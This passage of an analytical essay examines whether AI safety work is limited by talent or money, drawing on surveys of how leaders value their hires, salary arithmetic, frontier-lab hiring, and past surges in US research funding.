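The next two surveys, both by 80,000 Hours, separated junior from senior staff and fixed the period at three years. *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) asked how much compensation leaders would have needed if a typical recent hire had been unavailable to them or anyone else for a further three years. *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) asked how much they would need today if such a person had to stop working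 for them or anyone else for the next three years.

| Survey | Took part | Junior median | Junior mean | Senior median | Senior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 38 people | $250,000 | $1.2m | $1.0m | $7.6m |
| 2018 | 37 people | $450,000 | $1.05m | $3.0m | $7.4m |

In 2018 only 27 people put a dollar value on a senior hire, and 26 on a junior one. Nine of the 27 wanted $10 million or more, while a tenth would have accepted $380,000 or less. One extreme answer in 2017 raised the senior mean from $3.6 million to $7.6 million, so the medians are a better guide. But with so few answers, the medians are unsteady too. The senior median tripled in a year while the mean hardly moved, which could easily be chance.

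An organisation that loses an employee also saves the salary, so the figures should be read as additional to pay. At the 2018 medians, a junior employee was worth $150,000 a year more than they cost, and a senior employee $1 million more. If the junior employee earned $75,000, a year of their work was worth three times a donation equal to their salary. That would make the organisation talent-constrained by Todd's definition.

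Leaders also rated their own organisations as more constrained by talent than by funding. In 2018 the average ratings were 2.8 out of 4 for talent and 1.5 for funding. 80,000 Hours had also asked in 2017 how much more good an organisation could do over three years with twice the funding or with twice as many applicants of the same quality. The median answers from 18 people were 28 per cent for funding and 40 per cent for applicants. That gap is much smaller than the dollar figures suggest, though this isn't quite Todd's comparison either, because the question was about doubling the whole budget, not just the money for hiring.

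Only five of the 37 respondents in 2018 came from organisations or companies that worked mainly on AI, with one each from AI Impacts, MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and CHAI, the Berkeley research centre. Three more came from the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studied AI among other risks. Seven came from 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours did not publish individual answers, so readers cannot tell whether the AI safety organisations valued their staff more or less than the others did.

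Another question in that survey asked how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add someone to the movement who could get a technical AI safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million, and the middle 80 per cent ran from $350,000 to $8.2 million. These sums cover a whole career. They also depend on what respondents thought Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money, which might have been grants that year or global health spending 30 years later.

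Leaders also wanted people soon. The median respondent would have swapped their last good hire for two equally able people if the two arrived no more than two years later. That implies a discount rate of 41 per cent a year for hires. The median rate for donations was 16 per cent, meaning that $100 now was worth as much as $116 a year later. 80,000 Hours had little confidence in the figure for hires, partly because some respondents had no use for a second person with the same skills.

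In 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism ran a similar survey with 80,000 Hours, and 33 of the 56 people they asked replied, including one each from DeepMind and MIRI. The survey defined a talent constraint of 1 out of 5 as being able to hire many outstanding candidates, given the money and the capacity to absorb them, and 5 as being unable to find any of the people needed or losing good staff. An organisation with excellent applicants but too few managers should therefore have given itself a low score. Average ratings barely changed from 2018, which suggests either that suitable candidates were scarce or that respondents did not apply the definition strictly. When leaders named other limits, they most often mentioned management and the time needed to bring new people in. One wrote that learning new kinds of work and training people for it held them back much more than any lack of good candidates.

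### Why leaders who prize their staff hire slowly

Critics on the EA Forum thought the valuations did not match how the organisations behaved. They argued that if a colleague was worth millions, leaders should have been hiring everyone they could. Instead, the organisations had hired perhaps 30 to 50 people in the past year and turned away candidates who looked well qualified.

80,000 Hours replied that the question was about people employers had already found, tested, trained and learned to trust. A leader might want $3 million to give up a research director and still expect little from advertising for another.

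The earlier example of an organisation with five senior staff shows how large the difference can be. Finding a recruit takes 150 hours of senior time, training takes another 150, and three recruits in five work out. Suppose an hour of senior time is worth $500 and a trained junior is worth $450,000, the 2018 median. A recruit who doesn't work out is paid $50,000 before leaving.

| | Three in five work out | Two in five work out |
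|---|---|---|
| Chance of success × $450,000 | $270,000 | $180,000 |
| Finding the recruit | −$75,000 | −$75,000 |
| Training in the first year | −$75,000 | −$75,000 |
| Expected pay for a failed recruit | −$20,000 | −$30,000 |
| Expected gain from a search | $100,000 | $0 |

Searching for a new hire is worth less than a quarter as much as keeping a junior who is already trained. If only two in five recruits work out, the search is worth nothing, so the leaders could sensibly refuse to hire while still demanding $450,000 to lose the junior they have.

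Small differences between candidates can also matter a lot. 80,000 Hours' *Recap*, written in May 2019, imagines three people who would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 of value a year, each taking up $100,000 of a manager's time. After that cost, they are worth $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate produces 36 per cent more than the next but is worth five times as much, so an employer may badly want to hire the best candidate and have little reason to hire the next one as well.

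A high valuation can also mean that the organisation has little use for more money. Suppose a hire does as much good as $200,000 given to a typical charity, and an extra dollar does a tenth as much good at the organisation as at that charity. The organisation's leader would ask for $2 million to give up the hire if the organisation had to spend the money itself, but only $200,000 if it could pass the money on to the charity. 80,000 Hours expected that many respondents had not thought of passing the money on.

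Some answers may have been wrong, since most respondents seem to have spent only a couple of minutes on them. Losing a colleague is easier to picture than everything $3 million could buy, and respondents may also have been influenced by the previous year's high figures. On the other hand, they may have undervalued junior hires by overlooking the chance that one would become a manager and help the organisation hire more people later.

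80,000 Hours did not think the figures were absurd. At the time, GiveWell had about 25 staff and directed about $100 million a year to charities, so a recruit who made its recommendations 2 per cent better would add the equivalent of $2 million a year in donations. That makes seven-figure valuations believable for a charity evaluator or a large funder. It gives less support to such valuations at a small AI safety research group, which does not direct comparable sums.

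### What the figures meant for earning to give

One critic, who had recruited for an organisation outside effective altruism, agreed that hiring was expensive but thought this weakened the case for working at these organisations. Donors do not need training or supervision, so the critic saw every hidden cost of hiring as another reason to earn to give.

In the example above, someone with a job offer is worth $175,000 to the employer, because the search is over but the training and the risk of failure are still to come. Suppose this person could instead donate $300,000 over the same period. Donating then looks better than taking the job, provided that the organisation can use the money well, whereas the job would look better if it were valued at the survey's $450,000.

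80,000 Hours staff answered that donations meant to pay for new employees would bring the same hiring costs, so the costs cancelled out. The critic replied that these organisations were already growing as fast as they felt able to, so extra money would go on higher salaries, advertising or grants to others, none of which required another recruit. That reply follows from 80,000 Hours' own explanation of slow hiring. But if an organisation has only minor uses for extra money, a donation to it is worth less, and the donor should look for an organisation that is shorter of cash.

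They also disagreed about how much to subtract. The staff argued that leaders imagining the loss of an employee should already have counted the management time they would get back. That left only the time spent recruiting, perhaps a month of a senior employee's time. If that month was worth five months of a junior's time, subtracting it would reduce the value of a junior's three years by 5/36, or 14 per cent.

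The critic doubted that leaders had counted management time at all, and 80,000 Hours had written that it did not get respondents to consider the opportunity cost of their employees' time. The 14 per cent also leaves out the risk that a recruit fails, the largest deduction in the example. The critic therefore had the stronger case on the numbers, although a new recruit could still be worth more than most people can donate, especially in a senior post.

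80,000 Hours was by May 2019 advising people not to rely on the precise figures when choosing a career. It thought the figures were most relevant to recent hires who were considering leaving to earn money they would donate to the same employer. It still believed some of these jobs did a great deal of good, but estimated only 20 to 40 came up each year.

### Surveys since 2024

More recent valuations come from the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of leaders who work on building effective altruism. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 25 of them and asked separately about three things that the earlier question had combined.

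| What the money would replace | Junior mean | Senior mean |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the first-choice candidate instead of the second | $89,000 | $455,000 |
| Filling the post instead of leaving it empty | $272,000 | $1.45m |
| Such a person joining the movement, valued over a lifetime | $2.0m | $7.3m |

On these averages, an employer that had to take its second choice would keep about two-thirds of the value of filling the post. A candidate deciding whether to accept should therefore start with the $89,000 or $455,000, though the true figure is higher if the runner-up would do useful work elsewhere. The median respondent valued a second-choice junior at $95,000 more than an empty post, which Rethink Priorities thought might barely cover the cost of hiring. That would help explain why good applicants get rejected.

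The averages for filling a post are far below the 2018 averages, but the questions were different, so the drop is not evidence that the shortage eased. The 2018 question was about losing an existing employee for three years, during which nobody else could employ them either.

The same leaders' organisations could together have spent an extra $86 million over the following year, with a median of $5 million each, before their marginal spending became less than half as cost-effective. So leaders can value a hire at far more than a salary and still have plenty of good uses for a donation.

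Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and some later wrote that they had felt rushed. A member of the survey team guessed that if the valuations were too high, it was more likely because respondents wanted to give a socially acceptable answer than because they were confused. The organisers had invited people mainly for their role in decisions about branding and funding, so the results are weak evidence about AI safety in particular.

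*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports a later survey of 38 people running organisations that work on advanced AI, but gives no estimates of what a hire was worth in money. The respondents had trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI. Several thought that, outside technical research, talented people or those with one to three years of relevant experience could be ready after a course or fellowship. These answers fit Todd's 2018 point that fields lack specific skills rather than talent in general.

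In February 2026, leaders in AI safety and related fields met to discuss existential risk. In their memos, they broadly agreed that AI safety was limited by a lack of talent, not funding. An accompanying poll asked 59 attendees which risks and kinds of work should get more resources, but did not test whether talent or funding was the constraint. Technical safety research came tenth out of 14 options. One critic estimated that the invited group represented about 30 per cent of thinking on the subject.

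Individual organisations can also differ from the field. In 2025 Forethought, a research group that works on broad strategic questions, thought it might soon want to hire more people than it could afford. It was raising funds at the time and had not finished assessing its applicants, but this would fit an organisation becoming funding-constrained.

### What a better question would ask

The person at 80,000 Hours who wrote the original question asked about past hires because leaders could judge people they knew more reliably than people they hadn't met. In retrospect, the writer thought this was probably a mistake, because readers took the answers to be about future hires.

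80,000 Hours drafted a replacement question in which a genie offers the leader either a new applicant or a sum of money for any organisations the leader names. The applicant would be better than the next-best candidate by as much as the last successful hire appeared to be before starting work. This version removes the benefit of hindsight about how a hire turned out, and it lets the money go wherever it would do the most good. It also makes both options gains, because people often react more strongly to a loss than to an equal gain. But such an elaborate question is harder to answer reliably.

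For AI safety, the question would need to specify the job, since a research lead may be worth far more or less than a junior researcher. Employers could also report how many senior staff hours their last search took, how many strong candidates they rejected and why, and how many earlier recruits were still contributing after two years. These figures would show how much of a hire's value remains after subtracting the time and money spent finding and training them.

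Another commenter on the EA Forum suggested asking employers how their salaries compare with those elsewhere, whether they plan to offer more to the next recruit, and whether higher salaries would help them fill jobs. Employers actually set salaries, so researchers could check the answers against real offers. A leader who says a senior hire is worth $3 million but won't add $50,000 to an offer either has another reason to hold down pay or doesn't really believe the $3 million figure.

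## Whether higher pay attracts safety researchers, and what frontier labs changed

Economists usually take a lasting shortage of workers to mean employers are offering too little pay. On this view, if AI safety organisations had money and could not find researchers, they could have raised salaries until enough people applied.

In *On the concept of "talent-constrained" organizations*, Naik (2014) considered five explanations for an organisation that has money but says it cannot hire. It may be short of cash after all, or suitable people may not exist. Its leaders may believe that talented people should work for low pay, or may not want a newcomer to earn more than existing staff. Its funders may irrationally refuse to pay what good people cost. Naik found the last two explanations the most convincing in practice, and neither involves a real lack of people.

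*An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, a post on a personal blog, argues that an organisation desperate for a certain kind of researcher should have raised the salary a lot, and that if it could not afford to, it was short of money. The distinction between being short of talent and being short of money then becomes less clear.

Todd's definition partly avoids the dilemma because it compares a worker with the cost of hiring one at market rates. Someone on the EA Forum later suggested calling an organisation talent-constrained only if it offered competitive pay and still could not easily find the people it needed. By that standard, a nonprofit that offers half the market rate does not yet know whether it is talent-constrained. But it is hard to decide which market should set the rate, since a safety researcher may be comparing the nonprofit's offer with one from a frontier lab.

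### What an eleventh employee costs

Todd's 2018 article for 80,000 Hours explained why raising salaries can cost much more than it seems. Suppose an organisation has ten people on equal pay and must offer 10 per cent more to attract an eleventh. If only the new hire gets the higher rate, they cost 1.1 times the old salary. If fairness requires the same rise for everyone, the wage bill goes from 10 times the old salary to 12.1 times (11 × 1.1), so the eleventh person adds 2.1 times the old salary.

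For n employees on a salary of w, and a rise of r for everyone, the cost of one more person is

w × [1 + r(n + 1)].

The cost therefore depends heavily on how large a rise it takes to attract somebody.

| Rise needed to attract an eleventh person | Cost if only the newcomer gets it | Cost if everyone gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 old salaries | 1.55 old salaries |
| 10% | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 3.2 |
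| 100% | 2 | 12 |

The last row matches a pessimistic guess on the EA Forum that doubling salaries would enlarge the talent pool by only about 10 per cent.

Employers may have to raise everyone's pay even if nobody cares about fairness. Paying one researcher $200,000 weakens an organisation's bargaining position with the rest of its staff, because colleagues and applicants with similar skills can hold out for the same amount once they know about the salary.

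Whether a pay rise is worthwhile depends on how one values a hire. In 80,000 Hours' 2018 survey, the median value of a junior on $75,000 was three times their salary. At that value, an employer with ten such people should have been willing to raise everyone's pay by up to 18 per cent to get one more. But that figure was for someone already trained. In the earlier example, the expected gain from searching for a new recruit was only $100,000 over three years, while a 10 per cent rise for ten colleagues would cost $225,000 over the same period. The employer would then do better to leave pay alone.

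This calculation overstates the cost of raising colleagues' pay, because some of them may stay longer as a result and some may donate part of the rise. An employer can also limit the rise to one scarce role. If only two of the ten staff do the same job as the recruit, hiring the recruit costs 1.3 old salaries instead of 2.1. Todd himself thought that an organisation short of people for a particular role should seriously consider paying more for it, although he did not expect this to solve the whole problem.

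Higher pay also works slowly when people need years of training. One nonprofit can fill a post quickly by outbidding another, but this adds no researchers to the field. Higher salaries enlarge the field only when they draw people from other work, lead more people to train, or keep researchers from leaving.

### How much researchers care about pay

Todd's other reply was that salary is only one of many things that motivate people. If likely recruits do not care much about money, an employer can raise pay a lot and attract few of them. One employer in effective altruism, which had raised its salaries significantly in December 2014, found that pay was seldom the deciding factor in its hiring. Pay mattered more for engineers, however, and much of today's safety research needs engineers.

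A critic on the EA Forum replied that if 90 per cent of committed effective altruists were indifferent to pay between $50,000 and $200,000, more than 90 per cent of the software engineers and consultants among them should be giving away over half their income. Far fewer do. This is a good argument against the view that pay hardly matters, but it does not show how many people would change jobs for a given pay rise. Someone may keep most of a high salary and still turn down a higher one to do work they think is important.

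The people safety organisations most want would probably make the largest financial sacrifice by joining. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* estimates that moving from a large employer that pays near the top of the market to a small, lower-paying one can cut a salary by roughly half. The most able people also often receive more in bonuses and shares than in salary, and nonprofits offer almost none of either. Someone with a $300,000 salary and $300,000 a year in shares might therefore get $150,000 at a nonprofit, a quarter of their previous pay, while an average employee with no shares would lose only half.

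Higher pay might also attract people who only pretend to care about the mission, which was the worry behind the complaints of 2022. *Considerations on Compensation* raises it too, and adds that a headline about a local nonprofit paying engineers half a million dollars could damage the organisation's reputation, although the same publicity would bring in applicants who had never heard of it. Another worry, raised on the EA Forum, was that high pay might put off some of the most altruistic candidates, because they would expect a well-paid post to attract other good applicants and their own application to make less difference.

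Low pay deters some people who only pretend to care about the mission, but it also deters sincere people who have children, debts or no savings. Karnofsky noticed at GiveWell that some people who believed strongly in the mission needed much more pay than others, often because they were at a different stage of their careers. An employer that uses low pay to test motives may end up with the people who can afford to work there.

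### How frontier labs entered the market

These arguments began among nonprofits, which mostly competed with ordinary technology companies for staff. Frontier labs changed researchers' options by offering high pay for safety work itself.

According to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. Most of its early staff came from the AI safety community. It now has more than 5,000 employees, and its market value was about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026.

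OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In December 2023 it announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers, including people new to alignment. The grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million, and the largest were far bigger than the Long-Term Future Fund's usual grants.

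The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes a former researcher who said that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the safety of highly capable AI had left by August.

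Leike moved to Anthropic, and Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's commitment to safety seemed to have attracted other leading engineers. Lazzaro (2024) had suggested that distrust of OpenAI might be helping its rivals recruit. These moves support Todd's point about motives, because people chose between two rich employers partly on how each treated safety. They provide less evidence about nonprofits, since moving from OpenAI to Anthropic does not require a large pay cut.

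By August 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Candidates had to answer a question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reported that the company was asking them what they would do if the shares fell to zero. The Next Web pointed out that Anthropic was paying the highest salaries in AI.

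High pay had evidently not stopped people from applying, but it had made their motives harder to judge, as Todd and others had feared. An interview question does little to solve this, because applicants who want the money can guess the right answer. The reports are also about Anthropic's staff in general, most of whom do not work on safety.

### Where safety researchers work

Estimates of how many safety researchers work at frontier labs vary widely. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists about 600 people in technical AI safety, measured as full-time posts, and estimates another 500 in non-technical work such as policy. Sorted by type of employer, its technical list breaks down roughly as follows:

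| Employer | Technical safety staff, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | 90 | 15% |
| Government bodies | 50 | 8% |
| University groups | 130 | 22% |
| Independent nonprofits and smaller companies | 330 | 55% |

Anthropic has 40 of the lab staff, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. The UK AI Security Institute has about 50, more than any lab on the list. The numbers are informed guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and commenters thought the labs' figures were too low. One believed DeepMind's team had more than 40 people. The method can also miss staff who spend only part of their time on safety.

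The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson gave a much larger estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). According to a summary of her column in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 worked at OpenAI, 13 times its figure in the 2025 list, and two or three at xAI.

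The two counts probably use different definitions of safety, since hiring in the months between them cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. Mentat notes that Olson's total has no clear definition. For example, only one of them may include work to make a current product refuse dangerous requests. If all 373 people belonged in the 2025 list, the labs would employ about 42 per cent of technical safety staff instead of 15 per cent. Someone who had tracked the field in spreadsheets for years guessed that Anthropic alone employed about 55 per cent of the people working on safety. Another person doubted this, especially if the total included non-technical staff.

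### Growth or transfer

Labs may have enlarged the field by paying for people and equipment that philanthropy could not afford. They have the computing clusters and engineers that the academic safety lab mentioned earlier was short of. Their researchers can also study unreleased models and change how the company trains them. MATS Research interviewed employers in late 2025 and found that nobody outside the labs could study some of this work. For example, an engineer who adds a safety measure to a commercial model has to make sure that it does not make the model worse at coding or following instructions.

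The labs mostly fill these posts with engineers they already employ, because the work requires years of experience with large software systems. Many of those engineers would probably not have joined a safety nonprofit, so moving them into safety work adds people to the field. Labs also recruit security specialists, who can come from the much larger computer security industry. Nearly half of the lab jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board required security skills, according to an analysis cited in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*.

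The number of researchers outside the labs has also grown, so the labs' hiring did not leave the rest of the field with fewer people, at least in total numbers. The 2025 list has about 510 researchers outside the labs, whereas its compiler's 2022 estimate for the whole technical field, labs included, was 300. Some of that increase comes from better counting, because the new list includes organisations that the old one missed. But about 240 of the 510 work at organisations founded in 2023 or later, including the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

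The labs could still have taken the people who were hardest to replace. If an independent group loses a research lead, several junior researchers may have to stop their work. Higher pay can also draw people away from less visible jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that most organisers of university safety groups still hope to become researchers, partly because technical posts pay better, although the field badly needs people to run programmes and organisations.

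The invented field with ten research leads shows how hiring by labs could affect the people who stay. Its $6 million funds ten projects, each with one lead and three juniors, all earning $150,000. If labs hire three of the leads, seven projects remain and $1.8 million goes unspent. If employers then double the remaining leads' pay to keep them, each project costs $750,000, and the field can still afford all seven. But if employers have to double the juniors' pay too, for fairness, each project costs $1.2 million and the field can afford only five. Two leads then have no project, because competition from the labs has raised salaries and left the field short of money.

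The total effect depends on what the three who left do next. If each runs an equally good safety project at a lab, the labs and the independent groups together run eight projects, or ten if only the leads got a rise. If better equipment lets each of them run two projects, the totals are 11 and 13. If the labs move them to commercial work, the safety field loses them. The next section describes evidence from other sciences that gives some idea of how far new money raises wages instead of adding researchers.

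Equally good research may be worth less at a lab, because lab employees cannot provide an independent check on their own employer. Frazier (2026) argued in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that labs were drawing professors and students out of universities, and that society risked losing the expertise to govern what the labs build. Some critics go further and regard safety-minded labs as part of the danger. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. Someone who believes that would not count a new safety post at Anthropic as growth unless the work reduced the danger more than it added to it by helping the company compete.

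Public evidence on career moves comes mostly from well-known individuals, who have moved in several directions. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was leaving after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. At Open Philanthropy he had led a team that studied how much risk advanced AI posed. He accepted shares in Anthropic. He planned to keep his finances secure enough that he could afford to leave, but acknowledged that the shares might still distort his incentives. Karnofsky had made the same move earlier in 2025.

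Joe Benton moved in the other direction, leaving Anthropic's safety team in August 2026. He later explained in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that he would join METR. He thought that competition was pushing every frontier lab to invest too little in safety and that the public could not see what was happening inside the labs. He wanted to show that independent checks were possible. Benton's move suggests that time at a lab can also train people for independent work, since METR gained someone who knew how a frontier lab operates. But such cases cannot show how common the move is, because people who resign over safety attract more attention than those who stay.

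A proper count would record what everyone who took a safety job at a lab had done before. The previous job is only a first clue to what they would have done without the lab's offer, because a software engineer might have been about to join a safety nonprofit and a nonprofit researcher might have been about to leave the field. If labs hire H people, and a share t of them would otherwise have worked on safety elsewhere, the field immediately gains H × (1 − t) people. For Olson's 373 people, that would be about 300 if t were 20 per cent but only about 75 if it were 80 per cent.

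Researchers who would have worked elsewhere are not necessarily a loss, because their old employers may replace them. A nonprofit loses far more when it spends two years looking for a research lead than when it fills a junior post within a month. The count should therefore separate juniors from leads, and record how long each vacancy lasted and whether the replacement came from outside the field or left a gap at another safety organisation. Records of rejected offers would help isolate the effect of pay, because they would show how often candidates turned down a nonprofit for a lab and the difference in pay.

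Many safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024 and had to choose new employers at about the same time. If pay and equipment mattered most to them, they should mainly have gone to other companies. Leike and two other senior people did. John Schulman, a co-founder who led OpenAI's alignment work, left for Anthropic in August, and Lilian Weng, who led safety work, later joined the start-up Thinking Machines, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Three prominent people are too few to settle the matter, and they probably had better offers than their junior colleagues. A record of where the rest of the team went, and whether they still worked on safety two years later, would be more informative.

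## What happened when other sciences received a sudden increase in money

AI safety has too short a record to show what a large, sudden increase in money does to a field. Other sciences have had several such increases, and economists have studied two American cases: federal research spending from the late 1960s to the early 1990s, much of it military, and the doubling of the medical research budget between 1998 and 2003. They asked how much of the new money paid for more research and how much only made the same research more expensive.

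### Why a larger budget can buy the same research

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, begins with simple accounting. If N scientists each earn w, and salaries are the only cost, total spending is

E = N × w.

When the number of scientists is fixed, a 10 per cent rise in spending can only raise their pay by 10 per cent. A single laboratory can use a grant to hire more people, but it has to take them from other laboratories, so the country does no more research overall.

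In practice, higher pay attracts some newcomers. Suppose that 1 per cent more pay brings in ε per cent more scientists. Spending then rises by about 1 + ε per cent, and the share of the extra money that goes on higher pay is

1 / (1 + ε).

If nobody responds to higher pay (ε = 0), the share is 100 per cent. It falls to half when ε is 1 and to a fifth when ε is 4.

Romer thought American students responded weakly partly because they had little information about pay. His research assistant applied to 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering, and none told him what its graduates earned. Universities also had little incentive to expand science departments at the expense of others. They awarded about as many undergraduate engineering degrees in 1995 as in 1981, despite the growth of the computer industry. Foreigners responded much more. Between 1986 and 1995, science and engineering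 doctorates awarded to non-citizens doubled from about 4,500 to 9,000 a year, while those awarded to citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000.

### How much of the money went on pay

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Goolsbee tested whether federal research spending raised scientists' pay. He compared wages from the Current Population Survey, a regular government survey of American households, with changes in federal spending on research and development (R&D). The study covered 1968 to 1994, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999).

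Scientists' and engineers' pay rose when the government spent more on R&D, especially in occupations that did a lot of military work. Between 1980 and 1984, federal R&D spending grew by 11 per cent as a share of the economy. Romer reports Goolsbee's estimates that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 per cent. Mining, civil and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rise. That makes it more likely that the spending caused the increases, since a general boom in engineering should have raised their pay too.

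Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what government research money achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high, because they count higher pay as more research. If so, 23 to 33 per cent of the apparent gain (30/130 to 50/150) is only higher pay. Forbes ASAP reported that most of the money went on higher salaries, but Goolsbee wrote only that "a significant fraction" did.

In some fields, higher pay could have taken up most of the extra money. If spending on physicists had also grown by 11 per cent and had all gone on salaries, a 6.2 per cent pay rise would have left enough to employ only 4.5 per cent more physicists. But military work may have grown faster than the average, which would have left enough to employ more.

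Employers without government money also lost out. Federal projects raised the pay of electrical engineers, so computer manufacturers could afford less research of their own.

Later studies mostly found a smaller effect on pay. Thomson and Jensen (2013), in *The Effects of Government Subsidies on Business R&D Employment*, counted research workers directly in 25 rich countries. Employment responded to subsidies at least as strongly as spending had in earlier studies, so they saw no sign that rising wages had seriously distorted the earlier results. *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited*, which also compares rich countries, estimates that business research spending rises 20 to 30 per cent more than research employment. This implies that about a fifth of the extra money goes to things other than additional staff, probably in large part to higher wages. Lokshin and Mohnen (2012), in *Do R&D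 tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, studied a Dutch scheme that covers part of the wages of research staff. When the share it covered rose by a tenth, those wages rose by about 2 per cent at first and 2.4 per cent in the long run.

Public money can even lead companies to spend more of their own. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) used data on 26 industries in rich countries and on thousands of French firms. Governments sometimes subsidise industries that are doing badly, which can hide the benefits of a subsidy, so the paper concentrated on changes in defence budgets, which depend mainly on wars and politics. A 10 per cent rise in government-funded research led companies in the same industry to increase their own research spending by 5 to 6 per cent, and the extra research raised productivity. Government money may have helped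 to pay for laboratories and skills that companies could use in their own projects.

Moretti and colleagues found that the number of research workers rose much more than their pay, and suggested that workers had moved in from other industries or countries. The evidence for this finding is weaker, because the estimates based on defence budgets were too imprecise to rely on, except those for French industries.

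That may explain part of the disagreement with Goolsbee. An engineer who leaves a car company for an aircraft company adds to aerospace research but not to the country's supply of engineers. Someone who cares about national output should count the loss to the car industry, but someone who wants better aircraft may not. Funders of AI safety are more like the second person, since they would usually be glad if a researcher left commercial machine learning to work on safety.

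### The doubling of the medical research budget

The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) puts the rise at 76 per cent after consumer price inflation, compared with 40 per cent over the whole previous decade. The rise was 66 per cent when adjusted for the cost of biomedical research, which rose faster than consumer prices.

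Congress then almost stopped the growth. The budget rose by 3 per cent in 2004 and 2.2 per cent in 2005, and hardly changed in the next two years. By 2007, inflation had reduced its value by 6.6 per cent from 2004, or by 10.9 per cent when measured by biomedical prices. The budget was still far larger than in 1998.

Universities took on many more trainees while the money was growing. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) reports that admissions to biomedical doctoral programmes rose by 23 per cent in five years. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* explains that those students needed years to finish, so laboratories filled many of their new posts with people who already had doctorates from abroad. Postdocs, who hold temporary research jobs after a doctorate, grew in number by 18 per cent in the biological sciences. The number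 of principal investigators, the senior scientists who run laboratories, barely changed, so the new money mostly made existing laboratories larger.

Grant applications also kept increasing after the money stopped growing. The table shows the combined number of first-time and experienced applicants for the R01, the NIH's standard grant for a scientist with a laboratory, and each group's success rate.

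| Year | Applications | Awards | First-time success rate | Experienced success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 20,483 | 6,266 | 21.3% | 35.0% |
| 2003 | 24,702 | 7,450 | 20.5% | 35.1% |
| 2006 | 29,221 | 6,061 | 14.7% | 23.6% |

While the NIH's budget was doubling, awards and applications grew at about the same rate, so an applicant's chances stayed about the same. In 2006 the NIH made only 3 per cent fewer of these awards than in 1998, but it received 43 per cent more applications. If applications had stayed at their 1998 level, about 30 per cent would have succeeded, almost the same share as in 1998. Grants had also become larger, which helps explain why a much bigger budget paid for no more of them.

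Some of the extra applications came from the same people trying again. Scientists who feared having to close their laboratories sent in more proposals, and by 2007 successful applicants were writing about two for each award, according to *Be Careful What You Wish For*, an earlier article by Freeman and Van Reenen in *Issues in Science and Technology*. The reviewers' workload therefore peaked when the NIH had the least money to award. Freeman and Van Reenen also feared that scientists would choose safer subjects to please the reviewers.

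### What the new money achieved

Freeman and Van Reenen found little sign that the doubling had sped up research. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept growing each year, but no faster than before. Another study they cite compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with those who narrowly missed one. Winning made only a small difference to how much they published, though the difference was larger for younger scientists. Freeman and Van Reenen admitted that nobody knew what would have happened without the doubling, and that paper counts don't measure quality.

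Hur and colleagues compared surveys of biomedical postdocs from before the doubling and from near its end. Postdocs stayed longer in their temporary posts and published about as much on average as before. Total output may still have risen, because there were more postdocs. Foreign postdocs with permanent residence, however, published more without staying longer.

Many people who trained during the boom also found useful work outside universities. *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* found that, in one elite group who began their fellowships between 1992 and 1994, more went into industry than into tenured research posts. Medical benefits can take even longer to appear. Sampat (2023), in *Doubling Down*, called the effects of the doubling mixed, but noted that NIH money had contributed to the late stages of about a quarter of important drugs and was indirectly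 linked to nearly all of them. This is good evidence that medical research funding is valuable, but it does not show whether the money would have done more if it had arrived gradually.

### The level of funding and the speed of change

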